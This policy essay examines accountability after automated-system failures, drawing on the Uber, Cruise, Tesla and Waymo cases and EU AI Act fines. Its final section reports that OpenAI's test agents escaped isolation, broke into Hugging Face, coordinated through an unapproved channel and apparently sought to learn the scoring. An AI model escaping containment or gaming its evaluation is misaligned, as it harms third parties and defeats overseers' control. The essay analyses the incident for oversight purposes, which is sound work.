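The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risk inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and lacking measures against complacency. It attributed these failures to a weak safety culture. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and it rarely used its video of operators to check whether they watched the road. The report also criticised Arizona's limited oversight of testing.

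Only the operator faced prosecution. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, and in March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The operator had working brakes and enough time to use them, so she was not purely in a moral crumple zone. But some operators will predictably stop watching after thousands of uneventful kilometres, and only Uber could have put a second person in the car or reviewed the video. The prosecution might make other operators more careful, but it gave companies very little reason to change the job. Uber did, however, return to two operators and begin monitoring them in real time.

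### Cruise, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about six metres.

Cruise played a video of the event to officials, but its staff didn't point out the dragging, and its first written reports to NHTSA left it out. Cruise later hired a law firm, which found that internet problems had interrupted some of the video calls. The firm also blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators.

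California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The later penalties were mostly for what Cruise had failed to disclose:

| Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| California's utilities commission | A penalty of $112,500 |
| NHTSA | A penalty of $1.5 million and stricter reporting |
| US Department of Justice | A fine of $500,000, in an agreement under which Cruise admitted filing a false report |

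These add up to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company General Motors had spent billions on. Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more, because it couldn't carry passengers without it. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, the company dismissed nine other leaders in December, and a year later General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis.

The penalties show why concealment needs its own sanction. The crash began with another driver, and Cruise could have presented the dragging as a serious software fault that it had found and was repairing. Leaving it out gave others reason to doubt everything else the company reported. Under the deterrence rule, if a regulator had only a one-in-four chance of learning about the dragging without Cruise's disclosure, it should multiply the penalty by four. The authorities discovered the dragging within weeks, so the chance of being caught may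 have been higher than Cruise's staff assumed.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while the driver reached for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and overstated what the system could do. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator and had accepted responsibility for watching the road.

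In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The award of about $243 million stood, but Tesla could still pursue the appeal it had promised after the verdict.

The total is 5.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation. Under the deterrence rule, that multiple would imply that Tesla pays for only about one in six such harms. Juries don't calculate punitive damages this way, and this jury probably had retribution in mind too, but deterrence alone would justify the award only if Tesla paid for about that share of harms.

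The case also depended on a record of the crash that the car had sent to Tesla's servers. The company said for years that it could not find the record, but an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. If a regulator had ordered Tesla to preserve and hand over the record in 2019, the families would not have had to rely on a private expert.

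In Tempe, the criminal process dealt with the operator and left the company's decisions to the NTSB, which can't punish anyone. In the Miami civil case, the jury could divide responsibility between a person who stopped watching and a company that made this more likely. That case took six years and needed plaintiffs willing to go to trial, but splitting responsibility fits most failures of oversight better than choosing a single culprit.

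### Fines under the EU AI Act

European regulators will be able to fine companies for poor oversight without waiting for an accident. Article 99 of the EU's AI Act sets the maximum fines:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited uses of AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Other duties, including those on human oversight | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

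The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for inadequate oversight, while one with a turnover of €4 million could pay up to €120,000. The Act therefore avoids bankrupting small firms, but it deters them only weakly, since a small firm can cause as much harm as a large one.

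*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act splits responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer, so a regulator could fine either. If overseers keep following a planner's wrong assignments, the regulator will have to work out how much of the problem comes from the display and how much from the training. Fining only the deployer would be easier, because its staff made the visible mistake.

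Authorities can't fine anyone for breaching the Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems until those rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. Data protection law has already led to fines over inadequate human oversight. In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because its riders had no proper way to have a person review its algorithms' decisions.

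### Waymo's school bus recall: checking the repair

A company can accept responsibility and announce a repair without solving the problem. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished its software update. On 6 November 2026, the agency closed its original evaluation and opened a recall query into the repair.

Austin's school district documented 19 violations, according to Claims Journal. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six more. A recall query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) stresses, it is not a finding that the repair failed. NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential in its public summary.

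Even with the total, comparing the number of incidents before and after the repair could mislead. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair, and far more time has passed since. Suppose Waymo's cars had met 100,000 stopped school buses before the repair and illegally passed 10 of them, then met 500,000 afterwards and passed 15. Most of the incidents would have come after the repair, but the rate would have fallen from 10 to 3 per 100,000. These numbers are invented, and the real rate could just as well have risen. To find out, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars encounter stopped school buses.

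Waymo's defence has a similar problem. The company said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and decides to issue one, and few school buses run during the summer holidays. If the cars met 3,000 stopped buses in that time and passed none illegally, that would support a violation rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The statement doesn't include the number of stopped buses the cars met or the number of violations that nobody cited.

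NHTSA also has to sort the incidents by cause. One incident in Austin followed a remote agent's wrong answer, and updating the car's decision-making software would not necessarily prevent another like it. Waymo could have fixed the fault described in its recall, as it promised, and still have cars that pass school buses for other reasons, which would leave children waiting to cross little safer.

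It would be better if NHTSA and the company agreed in advance on the test for closing a recall. Waymo could replay the original incidents in simulation, stage stopped buses on a closed road, and include scenes in which the car requests help. NHTSA would choose some of the scenes without telling the company, then check monthly figures for violations and encounters with stopped buses. Until the results were in, the cars could avoid school bus routes during school hours.

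### After the OpenAI incident

A software agent's failure can involve several organisations. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although the test was supposed to isolate them. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The response so far includes parts of all five steps, but the parts don't fit together well.

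Part of the investigation was independent. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour. It found that agents had coordinated through an unapproved channel, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Most companies allow less independent investigation than this after a failure. But METR is not a regulator, so it can't force a company to preserve logs, order staff to testify or impose a penalty. It can explain what the agents did, but somebody else has to judge the people who designed and approved the test.

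In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this. One said they were told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and all three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

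If OpenAI's account is correct, it disciplined employees for mishandling information, and the dismissals don't settle who is accountable for the break-in. If the researchers' account is correct, the company made it riskier for staff to help an outside investigator, which harms both this investigation and the next. Outsiders can't tell which account is correct because OpenAI investigated the matter and imposed the sanction itself, but a court or an independent reviewer with access to the messages could. Companies could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, what staff may tell the investigator and how.

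California's lawsuit against OpenAI could provide the missing forum, because a court can demand documents, question witnesses under oath and order consequences. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The allegations have not been proven, and OpenAI can contest them. The case may take years, and the company releases new models every few months, so a judgement could concern safeguards that no longer exist.

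OpenAI describes its repairs in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the containment, and requires a review before a model moves from research to wider use. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The two incidents may have had different causes, but a second containment failure within about two months is a good reason to have someone outside the company check the new measures.

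The halt order would be the easiest to check. An outside tester could issue one without warning, on a job they chose, and time how long the output takes to stop. They could then find out what the agents did in those 35 seconds.
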